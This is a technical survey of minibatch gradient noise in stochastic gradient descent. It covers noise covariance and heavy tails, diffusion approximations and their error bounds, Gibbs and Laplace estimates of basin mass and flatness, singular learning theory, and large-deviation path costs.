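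The assumption about correlations is more fragile. One example is a regression line through the origin, whose only parameter is the slope. Half the inputs are 1 and half are 3, and the residuals are equally often positive and negative. If the residuals are ±1 at input 1 and ±3 at input 3, the average squared gradient is (1 × 1 + 9 × 9)/2 = 41, but the formula gives 2LH = 5 × 5 = 25, which is too low. If they are instead ±3 at input 1 and ±1 at input 3, the average squared gradient is 9, and the formula still gives 25, which is nearly three times too high.

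Interpolation makes H = G exact at the minimum, but it creates another problem. Wu and colleagues calculated the covariance for linear models that fit the targets perfectly, with Gaussian inputs and a fresh example at each draw. For B = 1 they found

C = 2LG + ∇L∇Lᵀ.

Near an interpolating minimum, L and ∇L∇Lᵀ both shrink as the square of the distance to the minimum, so the ∇L∇Lᵀ term never becomes negligible. With a single parameter, the true noise variance is exactly twice the approximation.

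Wu and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker property, that the noise is concentrated in directions of high curvature and its size is proportional to the loss. They measure it by the number

μ = B tr(CG) / (2L tr(G²)),

which is 1 if C = (2L/B)G. In small convolutional networks μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 when the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. It was also clearly positive throughout training for larger image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-110, on the CIFAR-10 images. This supports the general idea for modern architectures. But μ compresses two large matrices into one number, and a value near 1 doesn't show that they match direction by direction.

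### Directions without noise

The matrix C has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because the n deviations gᵢ − ∇L add up to zero. In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) stress that the noise in overparametrised models is therefore always degenerate. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, at least 950,001 directions receive no noise. These directions can change as the parameters move.

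If C is proportional to H, there is no noise in the flat directions. Minibatch noise then makes the iterates jump across a valley but does not push them directly along its floor. Models of SGD that assume equal noise in every direction are inaccurate here, and in large networks most of their noise is in directions where the loss barely changes.

### Whether the noise has heavy tails

The covariance is a poor guide to rare, very large shocks. In 2019 Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that such shocks are much more common in SGD than they would be under Gaussian noise. They proposed a symmetric stable distribution with tail index α, which is Gaussian when α = 2. When α is below 2, the probability of a shock larger than s falls like s^(−α), the variance is infinite, and the continuous-time process moves in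 sudden jumps. This matters for flat minima because a single jump can carry the iterates out of a basin, so the time they stay there depends more on the basin's width than on the height of its walls.

A finite data set has only finitely many possible minibatches, so the gradient noise has finite variance and cannot exactly follow a stable distribution with infinite variance. Such a distribution could still describe the noise well over the range of values that occur in practice.

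Xie and colleagues objected to the measurement because Simsekli and colleagues had pooled the entries of a gradient vector across all parameters and treated them as samples from one distribution. Pooling can create heavy tails from purely Gaussian noise. Suppose 99 per cent of the parameters have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the rest have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10. About 1 in 300 of the pooled entries then exceeds 10 in size, compared with about one in a trillion for a Gaussian with the same overall variance. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, proved that the method of Simsekli and colleagues can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

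Xie and colleagues instead drew many minibatches at fixed parameters and made a histogram of the length of the noise vector. It looked much like the one for Gaussian noise, both for a small network on MNIST and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They report this for batch sizes above 16 and expect heavier tails when B is close to 1. So the two groups disagreed partly because their histograms showed different quantities. Because the length combines all parameters, it could also hide heavy tails in parameters that contribute little to it.

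Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, examined single parameters across minibatches, which avoids both problems. They sampled 150 parameters from each of three networks trained on the CINIC10 images with a batch size of 400, and fitted three distributions. The average squared errors of the fits, multiplied by 10, were:

| Network | Gaussian | Stable, one tail index for all | Stable, a separate index for each parameter |
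|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet34 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet50 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |

A single tail index for the whole network, as in the 2019 proposal, fits worse than a Gaussian in all three cases. Using a separate index for each parameter improves on the Gaussian. Some improvement is expected because the Gaussian is a special case of the stable distribution, and the tail index is an extra free parameter. The spread between parameters is also large, for example 0.99 ± 0.61 against 1.42 ± 0.73 for ResNet50. Squared error over a histogram depends mostly on its centre, where nearly all the data lie. I read these results as good evidence that the noise in many individual parameters is not Gaussian, but weak evidence about how common extreme shocks are.

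*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* supports treating the gradient noise as Gaussian. It reports evidence that the noise has finite variance. It also uses the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how fast averages become Gaussian, to relate the error in the Gaussian approximation to the noise's kurtosis, a measure of how often large values occur.

Whether minibatch noise is Gaussian may matter little for a network's accuracy. Li, Malladi and Arora replaced it with Gaussian noise of the same covariance and got about the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly 89 per cent. But accuracy after an ordinary training run is not a sensitive test of rare events, and escape from a basin may depend on them.

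### From SGD to a diffusion

To derive the diffusion, measure time as t = ηk, so that each step takes a time η. A short period τ contains τ/η steps. If x hardly changes during this period, the gradient moves it by (τ/η) × (−η∇L) = −τ∇L. Each shock has covariance η²C, and τ/η independent shocks add up to a covariance of τηC. Brownian motion W has covariance τI over the same period, so multiplying it by the matrix square root of ηC gives shocks of the right size:

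dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(ηC(X)) dW.

The equation keeps the step size η because letting η go to zero with t fixed would remove the noise and leave only gradient descent in continuous time. The step size and the batch size B enter the equation only through the ratio η/B, as they do in the distribution of the iterates around a minimum when the step size is small. This is the basis of the linear scaling rule, which is to multiply the step size and the batch size by the same factor.

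Choosing a diffusion takes some judgement. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives two different diffusions for SGD with the same enlarged step size and batch size, and warns that some such models are more realistic than others.

The probability density ρ(x, t) of the diffusion follows the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L) + (η/2) Σᵢⱼ ∂²(Cᵢⱼρ)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The first term carries probability downhill and the second spreads it out. In one dimension, a stationary density has no net flow of probability at any point, so ρL′ + (η/2)(Cρ)′ = 0. The solution is

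ρ(x) ∝ (1/C(x)) exp(−(2/η) ∫ L′/C dx).

For constant noise C = σ² this is the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−L/T) with temperature T = ησ²/2.

Noise that grows with the loss gives a very different result. Setting C = 2Lh/B, the squared-error formula for a minimum with curvature h and positive loss, gives

ρ ∝ L^(−1 − B/(ηh)).

With B = h = 1 and η = 0.1, the density at a point where the loss is ten times its minimum is 10⁻¹¹ of the peak density. If the noise kept the strength it has at the minimum, it would be about 10⁻³⁹ of the peak density. Large excursions can therefore be common even when the individual shocks are not heavy-tailed. Mori and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed stationary distributions are typical of squared error.

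In several dimensions there is usually no such formula, because probability can keep circulating in the stationary state. The stationary distribution may not even have a density. Suppose the loss is quadratic, only the first of two parameters receives noise, and the Hessian does not couple them. The second parameter then settles at its minimum, and the stationary distribution lies on a line. If the Hessian does couple them, the gradient passes the noise on to the second parameter. Barbieri and colleagues proved that the diffusion with the true minibatch covariance has at least one stationary distribution if the gradient pulls distant parameters inward strongly enough and the noise is bounded and varies smoothly enough. The theorem does not cover linear regression with squared error, because its noise is unbounded.

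### How accurate the diffusion is over a fixed time

*Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms (2015)* introduced this approach to SGD, and Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, gave a full proof in a more general setting. They compare distributions instead of individual paths, since SGD and the diffusion use different random numbers. For any fixed time T and any sufficiently smooth function g that grows at most polynomially, they proved

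|E g(x(k)) − E g(X(ηk))| ≤ Kη for all k ≤ T/η.

The constant K does not depend on η. The noise need not be Gaussian, because the proof uses only the first few moments of each step. The mean and covariance of one SGD step match those of the diffusion up to an error of order η², and over T/η steps these errors add up to order η. The main restriction is that the gradient of each example's loss must not change too abruptly.

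Li, Tai and E reduce the error to order η² by replacing L in the drift with L + (η/4)|∇L|². On a parabola with curvature h and ηh = 0.1, one SGD step without noise multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.9. Without noise, the simple diffusion multiplies it by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 and the corrected one by e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.9003. But for ηh = 1.9 the SGD multiplier is −0.9, and neither diffusion can reproduce this overshooting in very sharp directions because an exponential is never negative.

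The theorem does not say whether a step size used in practice is small enough. Simulating the diffusion directly would require full gradients and noise covariances at a great many tiny time steps. Li, Malladi and Arora found a cheaper test, which they call stochastic variance amplified gradient. It divides the step size by a whole number m and combines the gradients of two independent minibatches with weights

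(1 + √(2m − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2m − 1))/2.

The weights add up to 1, so the mean gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to m, so the noise covariance is m times as large, which keeps the noise per unit of time the same despite the smaller steps. For m = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and as m grows it converges to the diffusion for the original η, with an error of order 1/m over a fixed time.

In standard image classification settings, test accuracy stayed the same as m increased, so neither the discrete steps nor the non-Gaussian part of the noise seems essential to how well SGD generalises for these networks. The theorem behind the test assumes smoothness. Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, satisfy this assumption only if their weights stay away from zero and infinity. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms (2022)*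 extends the method to algorithms that adapt each parameter's step size during training.

Li, Malladi and Arora also found that, in networks with normalisation layers, the diffusion can be accurate in the long run only if the noise in the gradient is large compared with the average gradient. Large batches reduce the noise and can violate this condition, which helps to explain why the linear scaling rule breaks down for them. The rule can also work when the diffusion is inaccurate, so its success does not prove that the diffusion is accurate.

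### Why the approximation can fail over infinite time

The constant K depends on the time T and the number of parameters, and Li, Tai and E do not work out how fast it grows. Moving along a manifold of minima takes about 1/η² steps, or a time of 1/η, and crossing between basins takes exponentially long, so both take longer than any fixed T once η is small enough.

When the loss has several basins, SGD and the diffusion can behave completely differently in the long run. Take L = (x² − 1)²/4, with minima at −1 and 1, and shocks of ±0.3 with equal probability. The steepest slope between x = 0 and x = 1 is about 0.385. For small η the shocks can't overcome this slope, so SGD started at x = 1 never leaves that basin and its average position stays near 1. Brownian motion is unbounded, so the diffusion eventually crosses in both directions. Its stationary distribution is symmetric, with mean 0.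 Over time, the gap between the two means therefore approaches about 1, however small η is.

*Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem and proves a long-run result for a single basin. The result assumes that every minibatch loss is strongly convex in a ball around the minimum and that the noise there is bounded. For small enough η, iterates that start in the ball never leave it. The proof uses the first two terms of an expansion of the diffusion's averages in powers of η, rather than the diffusion itself. These terms depend only on the loss and noise inside the ball, so they are unaffected by the possibility that the diffusion escapes. The two terms approximate the average of any smooth function of the iterates with an error of order η² at all times.

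The result concerns averages and does not require the stationary distribution to have a density. In one of their examples the loss is a parabola with curvature 1 and the shocks are ±½. The stationary distribution is uniform on an interval for η = ½, and it lies on a set of total length zero for η between ½ and 1. Some exceptional step sizes below ½ also give a distribution without a density. The diffusion has a smooth Gaussian density for every η in this example, and for small η it still gives nearly the right averages.

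Feng and colleagues' theorem cannot determine how SGD divides its time between basins, because under its assumptions the iterates never leave the basin where they start. Azizian and colleagues address that question by working with the SGD steps directly.

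## Laplace's method and the weight of each minimum

If the gradient noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, the stationary distribution of the diffusion has an explicit formula. The fraction of time the diffusion spends in a basin is an integral, which Laplace's method approximates from the loss and the curvatures at the minimum. This approximation gives more weight to flat minima, with flatness measured by the determinant of the Hessian. Real minibatch noise is not uniform, so much of the debate is about how far this result applies to SGD.

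### The Gibbs distribution

With C = σ²I and temperature T = ησ²/2, the Fokker–Planck equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L + T∇ρ).

The Gibbs distribution ρ = exp(−L/T)/Z is stationary here, as it is in one dimension. Its gradient is −ρ∇L/T, so the two terms in the bracket cancel at every point. The constant Z is the integral of exp(−L/T) over all parameter settings.

Z must be finite, so the loss must grow far from the origin. Growth like any positive power of the distance is enough. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) gives logarithmic growth as a borderline case. If L grows like a·log|x|, the density falls like |x|^(−a/T), and in d dimensions its total mass is finite only for T below a/d. At higher temperatures the iterates can escape to infinity, which a penalty on large weights prevents.

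The Gibbs density at a point depends only on the loss there, so a flat minimum and a sharp one with equal loss have the same density. The flat one gets more mass only because more points around it have low loss.

### The mass of a basin

Near minimum i the loss is approximately Lᵢ + ½δᵀHᵢδ. At low temperature almost all of the basin's mass lies where this approximation holds. Each direction with curvature h then contributes a Gaussian integral √(2πT/h), and the product over all directions is

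mass of basin i ≈ exp(−Lᵢ/T) (2πT)^(d/2) / √(det Hᵢ),

up to the common factor 1/Z. For two minima A and B,

mass(A)/mass(B) ≈ √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp((L_B − L_A)/T).

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) used this ratio in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* to argue that with more noise, the width of a minimum matters more relative to its depth. Their determinant factor is correct, but the exponent they print is a quarter of the one that follows from their own diffusion.

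Suppose there are 100 parameters and every curvature of one minimum is half the corresponding curvature of the other. The determinants differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so at equal loss the flat minimum gets 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the mass. A small difference in loss can cancel this advantage. Since 2⁵⁰ = e^34.7, the two masses are equal if the flat minimum's loss is higher by about 35T. This is less than the iterates' average excess loss within either basin, which is 50T above the minimum.

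If the flat minimum's loss is 0.1 higher and σ² = 1, the preference depends on the step size as follows:

| η | T | Loss difference in units of T | Mass of flat basin ÷ mass of sharp basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 20 | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 40 | 0.005 |
| 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 80 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Halving the step size from 0.01 to 0.005 reverses the preference. As T goes to 0, all the probability mass concentrates at the minimum with the lowest loss, however sharp it is. Flatness determines which minimum has more mass only when their losses are equal or differ by a modest multiple of T.

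Weighting by the determinant can also favour a minimum that is sharp by other measures, such as the largest curvature. At equal loss, a minimum with curvatures 10 and 0.1 gets four times the mass of one with curvatures 4 and 4.

The formula gives the mass of a single basin, so a network's sharp minima can together hold most of the total mass if there are enough of them. In the example, 2⁵⁰ sharp minima would have the same total mass as one flat minimum. The quadratic approximation must also hold at distances well beyond the standard deviation in any single direction. With 100 curvatures of 1 and T = 0.005, the iterates have a standard deviation of 0.07 in each direction, but their typical distance from the minimum is 0.7.

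### Minima that form curves and surfaces

On a manifold of minima the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, so the formula gives an infinite mass. The remedy is to integrate only across the manifold. If it has dimension k, there are d − k directions perpendicular to it. Write H⊥ for the Hessian restricted to these directions. The mass per unit of length, area or volume along the manifold is then approximately

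exp(−L/T) (2πT)^((d−k)/2) / √(det H⊥).

The mass near a higher-dimensional manifold of minima has fewer factors of √T, and when T is small enough, this outweighs any fixed difference in curvature. Suppose a function of two parameters has an isolated minimum with both curvatures equal to 1 and, at the same loss, a closed curve of minima with length 1 and perpendicular curvature 10,000. The curve's mass is about 6 per cent of the isolated minimum's mass at T = 0.005, but almost six times the isolated minimum's mass at T = 0.0000005.

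Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, proved the general result for minima that form a union of smooth compact manifolds, under smoothness conditions on the loss. As T goes to 0, the Gibbs distribution converges to a distribution only on the manifolds of highest dimension, whose density with respect to length, area or volume is proportional to (det H⊥)^(−1/2).

De Bortoli and Desolneux (2022), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, added a convergence rate by showing that the Wasserstein distance from the limit is at most of order √T if the loss is the squared length of a vector F(x). They assume that F grows at infinity and that its derivative matrix has full rank at the minima. Squared error has this form, with F proportional to the vector of residuals. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the model's outputs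 on the n training examples. For a model that fits every example, the limiting density is proportional to 1/√(det JJᵀ). A solution therefore gets more weight if these gradients are short or nearly parallel, so that small parameter changes alter the n outputs little or in much the same way.

With 50,000 targets there are 50,000 perpendicular directions, so halving every curvature multiplies the density by 2^25,000. The curvature factor is the same at every minimum of Josz's function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, because they all have the same perpendicular curvature. At positive temperature T, the valley still favors minima near the origin, because it narrows farther out, which lowers the density at distance x₁ by a fraction of about ¾Tx₁². This preference vanishes as T goes to 0.

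Hwang's theorem assumes compact manifolds, which Wojtowytsch calls unrealistic for deep learning. If a valley of minima extends to infinity without narrowing fast enough, the Gibbs distribution does not exist.

### Where manifolds of minima cross

Hwang's theorem also does not cover sets of minima that cross, such as those of the function x₁²x₂², which is zero on both coordinate axes. At the point (a, 0) the perpendicular curvature is 2a², so the density along the axis is proportional to 1/|a|. The integral of 1/|a| diverges at the origin, which suggests that the mass concentrates there as T goes to 0.

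A different measure of flatness covers such points. Take a small ball around a minimum and consider the volume of the points in it whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For analytic losses, which equal their Taylor series near every point, this volume behaves for small ε like

c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Some values are:

| Loss near the minimum | λ | m |
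|---|---|---|
| Positive curvature in all d directions | d/2 | 1 |
| Smooth k-dimensional manifold, positive curvature across it | (d − k)/2 | 1 |
| x⁴, one parameter | 1/4 | 1 |
| x₁⁴x₂², at the origin | 1/4 | 1 |
| x₁²x₂², at the origin | 1/2 | 2 |

The mass near the minimum is of order exp(−L/T) T^λ (log 1/T)^(m−1). At equal loss and small T, the minimum with the smallest λ has the most mass, and if several share that λ, the one with the largest m does. The sizes of the curvatures affect only the constant factor c, so two isolated quadratic minima have the same λ even if one is a million times sharper. Smooth, invertible changes of the parameters leave λ unchanged, but they can change the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

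The concept comes from Watanabe's singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian inference for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) computes λ for a network with one hidden layer of K units that square their input. With p inputs and q outputs, the network has K(p + q) parameters. For a typical solution with a moderate number of units, λ = K(p + q − 1)/2. Each unit loses one effective parameter because doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 10 outputs and 10 hidden units, λ is 145 instead of 150, which is half the number of parameters.

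A larger multiplicity is only a weak advantage. For x₁²x₂² on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the share of the mass with both coordinates within 0.1 of zero is 18 per cent at T = 10⁻⁴, 42 per cent at T = 10⁻⁶ and 69 per cent at T = 10⁻¹². This share tends to 100 per cent as T tends to 0, but only logarithmically.

### Larsson's motion towards singular points

The Gibbs distribution gives long-run proportions without showing how the iterates reach them. In August 2026, Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied the motion itself. The equation is

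dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dW,

where V is a non-negative analytic function, W is Brownian motion and the process starts at a point where V = 0. For uniform noise of variance 2, this is the SGD diffusion with β = 1/η, if one unit of time stands for 1/η² steps. Large β keeps the process close to the zero set of V.

Larsson's main example is V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂), which is zero on both axes. Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin:

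1. The coordinate x₂ jitters quickly around zero, at distances of order β^(−1/(2k₂)).
2. Averaged over this jitter, βV equals 1/(2k₂), wherever x₁ is.
3. The force on x₁ is −2k₁βV/x₁, so its average is −(k₁/k₂)/x₁.

Noise across the axis thus pulls x₁ towards the origin, more strongly as x₁ gets closer. If k₁ > k₂, the process reaches the origin and gets trapped on the x₂-axis, where λ is 1/(2k₁) instead of 1/(2k₂). It keeps moving along that axis and can pass through the origin again. If k₁ = k₂, the process reaches the origin and stops there.

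For V = x₁⁴x₂², the approximate equation gives an average time of x₁²/2 to reach the origin. Starting from x₁ = 1 with η = 0.01, this takes about 5,000 steps. The process reaches the flatter axis this quickly because it has no barrier to climb.

For general V, Larsson divides the zero set into pieces on which λ and m are constant. An expression called a Dirichlet form determines the random motion. He proves that, for suitable test functions, this form converges after rescaling to a separate form on each piece. Each limiting form defines a random motion on its piece. Within the region considered, this motion can leave a piece only by reaching a more singular one, which has a smaller λ, or the same λ and a larger m.

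This describes a candidate for the limit, but Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to it or that the motions on the separate pieces join into a single process. The method requires uniform noise and an analytic loss, which excludes networks whose activation functions have a kink. It also doesn't cover noise with covariance equal to the Hessian, which he calls an interesting case. The limit can also be a poor description at realistic temperatures. For the loss x₁²x₂², the limiting process stays at the origin, but at T = 10⁻⁶ most of the Gibbs mass in the square is still more than 0.1 away from it.

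### Noise that vanishes with the loss

For a network that fits all its training data, uniform noise is wrong in an obvious way, because minibatch noise disappears at the minimum. Wojtowytsch keeps the noise equal in all directions but makes its variance proportional to the loss: C = sL·I, where s is a constant. Probability stops flowing when

ρ∇L + (ηs/2)∇(Lρ) = 0.

Dividing by (ηs/2)Lρ gives ∇log ρ = −(1 + 2/(ηs)) ∇log L, so

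ρ ∝ L^(−a), with a = 1 + 2/(ηs).

Wojtowytsch has 1/(ηs) instead of 2/(ηs) because his version of the Fokker–Planck equation lacks a factor of ½. As in one dimension, the density is a power of the loss and is infinite at L = 0.

The density has finite total mass only if its integral converges both near the minima and far from them. Suppose the minima form a compact manifold with L = 0 and q perpendicular directions of positive curvature. At distance r from the manifold, the density is of order r^(−2a) and the volume between r and r + dr is of order r^(q−1) dr, so the integral converges near the manifold only if a < q/2. If the loss grows like |x|^γ far away, the integral converges there only if a > d/γ. Both conditions can hold only if γ > 2d/q, which rules out quadratic growth. With d = 1,000,000 parameters and q = 50,000 perpendicular directions, the loss would have to grow faster than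 the 40th power of the distance.

If the noise is too weak to meet the condition a < q/2, the power law has infinite mass near the manifold. In that case, Wojtowytsch expects the iterates to converge to a point on the manifold, and the point may depend on where they started. Every distribution on the manifold is stationary at any noise level, because an iterate stops moving once it reaches zero loss.

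Wojtowytsch also examines the limit as the noise falls towards the threshold a = q/2, where the distributions collapse onto the manifold. The limiting density is proportional to the average of (νᵀH⊥ν)^(−q/2) over all unit vectors ν perpendicular to the manifold. He interprets this as a different notion of flatness from the determinant. For two perpendicular curvatures h₁ and h₂, he gives the density as 1/agm(h₁, h₂), where agm is the arithmetic-geometric mean, which lies between the ordinary average and √(h₁h₂). A single small curvature would then matter much less than under the determinant.

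The difference appears to come from a wrong exponent. For q = 2 the general formula contains (νᵀH⊥ν)^(−1), but the calculation of the arithmetic-geometric mean uses the power −½. With the correct power the average is exactly 1/√(h₁h₂), and for any q it is exactly (det H⊥)^(−1/2). This is because any density that depends only on the loss weights equally deep quadratic minima by the volume of their low-loss regions, and that volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant.

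What does change is the trade-off between flatness and loss. If all minima have positive loss and a > d/2, integrating the power law around two quadratic minima gives

mass(A)/mass(B) ≈ √(det H_B / det H_A) · (L_B/L_A)^(a − d/2).

The ratio of the losses now matters instead of their difference. With d = 100 and ηs = 0.01, a is 201, and a 26 per cent higher loss at the flat minimum cancels its advantage of a factor of 2⁵⁰.

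### Noise that differs between directions

The determinant rule can fail even when the noise is constant, if its strength differs between directions. Let the loss be L₁(x₁) + L₂(x₂), where each part has two minima with equal curvature, one 0.1 higher than the other. If the noise gives temperatures of 0.005 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−L₁/0.005 − L₂/0.01). The minimum whose extra loss comes from L₂ then has e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the mass of the one whose extra loss comes from L₁, although both have the same total loss and the same Hessian.

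Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) generalise this in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*. They write the stationary density as exp(−2v/T′), where T′ is the ratio of step size to batch size and v is an "effective potential" that depends on both the loss and the noise covariance. Laplace's method still applies, with the depth and curvature of v in place of those of the loss. Their formula requires that no probability circulates in the stationary state and that the noise covariance is invertible. The covariance of minibatch noise is not invertible when the model has more parameters than examples, so for that case they analyse a modified SGD with added Gaussian noise and a penalty on large weights. When the noise is stronger in sharp basins, the preference for flat ones can be exponential in 1/η.

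Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, tested how much the noise model matters in networks made only of matrix multiplications. They simplified the dynamics by assuming that the layers are balanced and aligned with the target. Under these assumptions, each learned component settles at a single value without label noise, as under gradient descent, but approximately follows a Gibbs distribution when the labels are noisy. In their experiments, a model in which the noise varies with position and direction predicted the distribution at the end of training better than a model with uniform noise.

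### SGD as Bayesian inference

The determinant factor also appears in Bayesian statistics. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) starts from the posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nL) if L is the average negative log-likelihood plus a suitable penalty on large weights. The evidence for a minimum is the integral of this function over the minimum's basin. Laplace's method approximates the integral as the function's height at the minimum times an "Occam factor". This factor is roughly the fraction of the prior's volume that is compatible with the data, so it is small for sharp minima. For example, if the data narrow each of ten parameters to a tenth of its prior range, the factor is 10⁻¹⁰.

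Under uniform noise, the Gibbs distribution equals the posterior when T = 1/n, and the mass of each basin is then proportional to its evidence. At other temperatures, SGD samples a tempered posterior in which each example has weight 1/(nT). With n = 50,000, B = 128 and a single-example gradient variance of 1 per coordinate, the step size that gives the true posterior is about 0.005. At η = 0.1, each example has a twentieth of the weight it has in the true posterior.

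Smith and Le acknowledge that real minibatch noise is neither uniform nor constant, but cite Keskar and colleagues' finding that it has similar effects. In their own experiments, which trained a network with 800 hidden units on handwritten digits, the batch size with the best test accuracy was proportional to the step size across two orders of magnitude. For training sets above about 20,000 images, it was also proportional to the number of examples. Both findings are consistent with there being an optimal value of nT. But the first would follow from any theory in which SGD's behavior depends on η and B only through η/B, whatever the shape of the noise. Smith and Le calculated the evidence only for logistic regression, so the experiments do not show that training settled in basins in proportion to their evidence.

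Jastrzębski and colleagues consider the Gibbs calculation's assumptions of uniform noise and exponentially long training too restrictive to apply directly to practical networks. Elsewhere in their paper, they assume C = H. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, found numerically that the resulting relationships may not hold beyond that special case.

Newer work tries to keep part of the Bayesian account. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) argues that SGD samples a tempered posterior restricted to the regions it can reach. It also reports that, late in training, weights move more slowly than Brownian motion would. Its derivation obtains the Gibbs form by assuming that a single constant describes how fast the weights spread within a region. Cullen and colleagues use λ only to rank basins by Bayesian preference, and treat when SGD moves between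 them as a separate, empirical question.

### Whether SGD favours simple functions

The 2023 forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* uses the Gibbs distribution to argue that, at equal loss, simple functions are more probable than complex ones. A computer stores each parameter with finitely many bits, so a network has finitely many settings, and many of them compute the same function. If each setting has probability proportional to exp(−L/T), a function's probability is proportional to exp(−L/T) times the number of settings that compute it. According to the post, simple functions have more settings because they fix only a few bits and leave the rest free. For example, a function that fixes 20 of 100 bits has 2³⁰ times as many settings as one that fixes 50. The two would be equally probable if the simpler function's loss were about 21T higher.

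The counting argument is correct given its premises. How well the number of parameter settings tracks simplicity depends on the architecture, and the post assumes one flexible enough for it to do so. Much of the discussion in the comments was about what singular learning theory adds. One commenter considered the model θ₁θ₂x with loss θ₁²θ₂². Every minimum computes the zero function, so counting settings per function cannot explain a preference for the origin. The post's author replied that there are more near-optimal settings around the origin than around other minima. This is correct, although the advantage is only logarithmic in T.

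The post's more serious weakness is that its first step treats the Gibbs distribution as a basic fact about SGD. The distribution holds for uniform noise. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, SGD receives no noise in the directions in which the parameters can vary without changing the function, so it has no direct way to sample the many equivalent settings evenly. Corlouer and colleagues cite earlier work in which SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, gets stuck along such directions.

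Slow crossings between basins are a further obstacle, even when the long-run preference is strong. In equilibrium, crossings between two basins are equally frequent in both directions. So if the flat basin has 2⁵⁰ times the mass of the sharp one, the chance per step of crossing from sharp to flat must be 2⁵⁰ times the chance of crossing back, but both can be tiny. At T = 0.005, climbing a barrier of height 0.2 takes on the order of exp(0.2/0.005) steps, or about 10¹⁷.

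## Large deviations and the long-run distribution of SGD

When the noise is uniform, the Gibbs distribution gives each basin's long-run share. For other noise there is usually no formula for the stationary density, but large deviations theory, the study of exponentially small probabilities, still lets us work out how fast each share grows or shrinks as η goes to zero. Freidlin and Wentzell developed a version for systems that follow a fixed rule with small random shocks. In 2024, Azizian and colleagues extended it to SGD without replacing SGD with a diffusion.

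### The cost of a path

Measure time as t = ηk, as for the diffusion. Without noise, SGD moves at velocity −∇L. To move at some other velocity v for a short period τ, it needs shocks whose average makes up the difference, v + ∇L. The period contains τ/η steps. If the shocks are Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction, their average has variance ησ²/τ, so the probability of the required average is roughly

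exp(−τ|v + ∇L|² / (2ησ²)).

Multiplying these probabilities over successive periods gives the probability that SGD stays close to a whole path γ. It is about exp(−S/η), where

S(γ) = ∫ |γ′(t) + ∇L(γ(t))|² / (2σ²) dt.

S is the action of the path, which measures how unlikely the path is. A path that follows the gradient downhill has zero action, while the action of a path that stays still on a slope grows with time.

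For non-Gaussian noise, the integrand depends on the whole distribution of the shocks, not only on their variance. For example, suppose each shock is +a or −a with equal probability. The average is a only if every shock is +a, which has probability 2^(−τ/η). The integrand is therefore log 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian noise of the same variance. An average above a is impossible, so the integrand there is infinite.

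### The cheapest way up

The quasi-potential from one point to another is the lowest cost of any path between them, however long the path takes. For uniform Gaussian noise we can find it by expanding the square:

|γ′ + ∇L|² = |γ′ − ∇L|² + 4 γ′·∇L.

The last term integrates to four times the change in loss, so

S(γ) = ∫ |γ′ − ∇L|² / (2σ²) dt + (2/σ²)(L(end) − L(start)).

The remaining integral is zero if γ′ = ∇L, which is gradient descent run backwards. The path of least action up a height D therefore retraces the way down, and its action is 2D/σ². Climbing a constant slope at half or twice this speed increases the action by 12.5 per cent, because the slower climb must overcome the gradient for longer and the faster one needs larger shocks.

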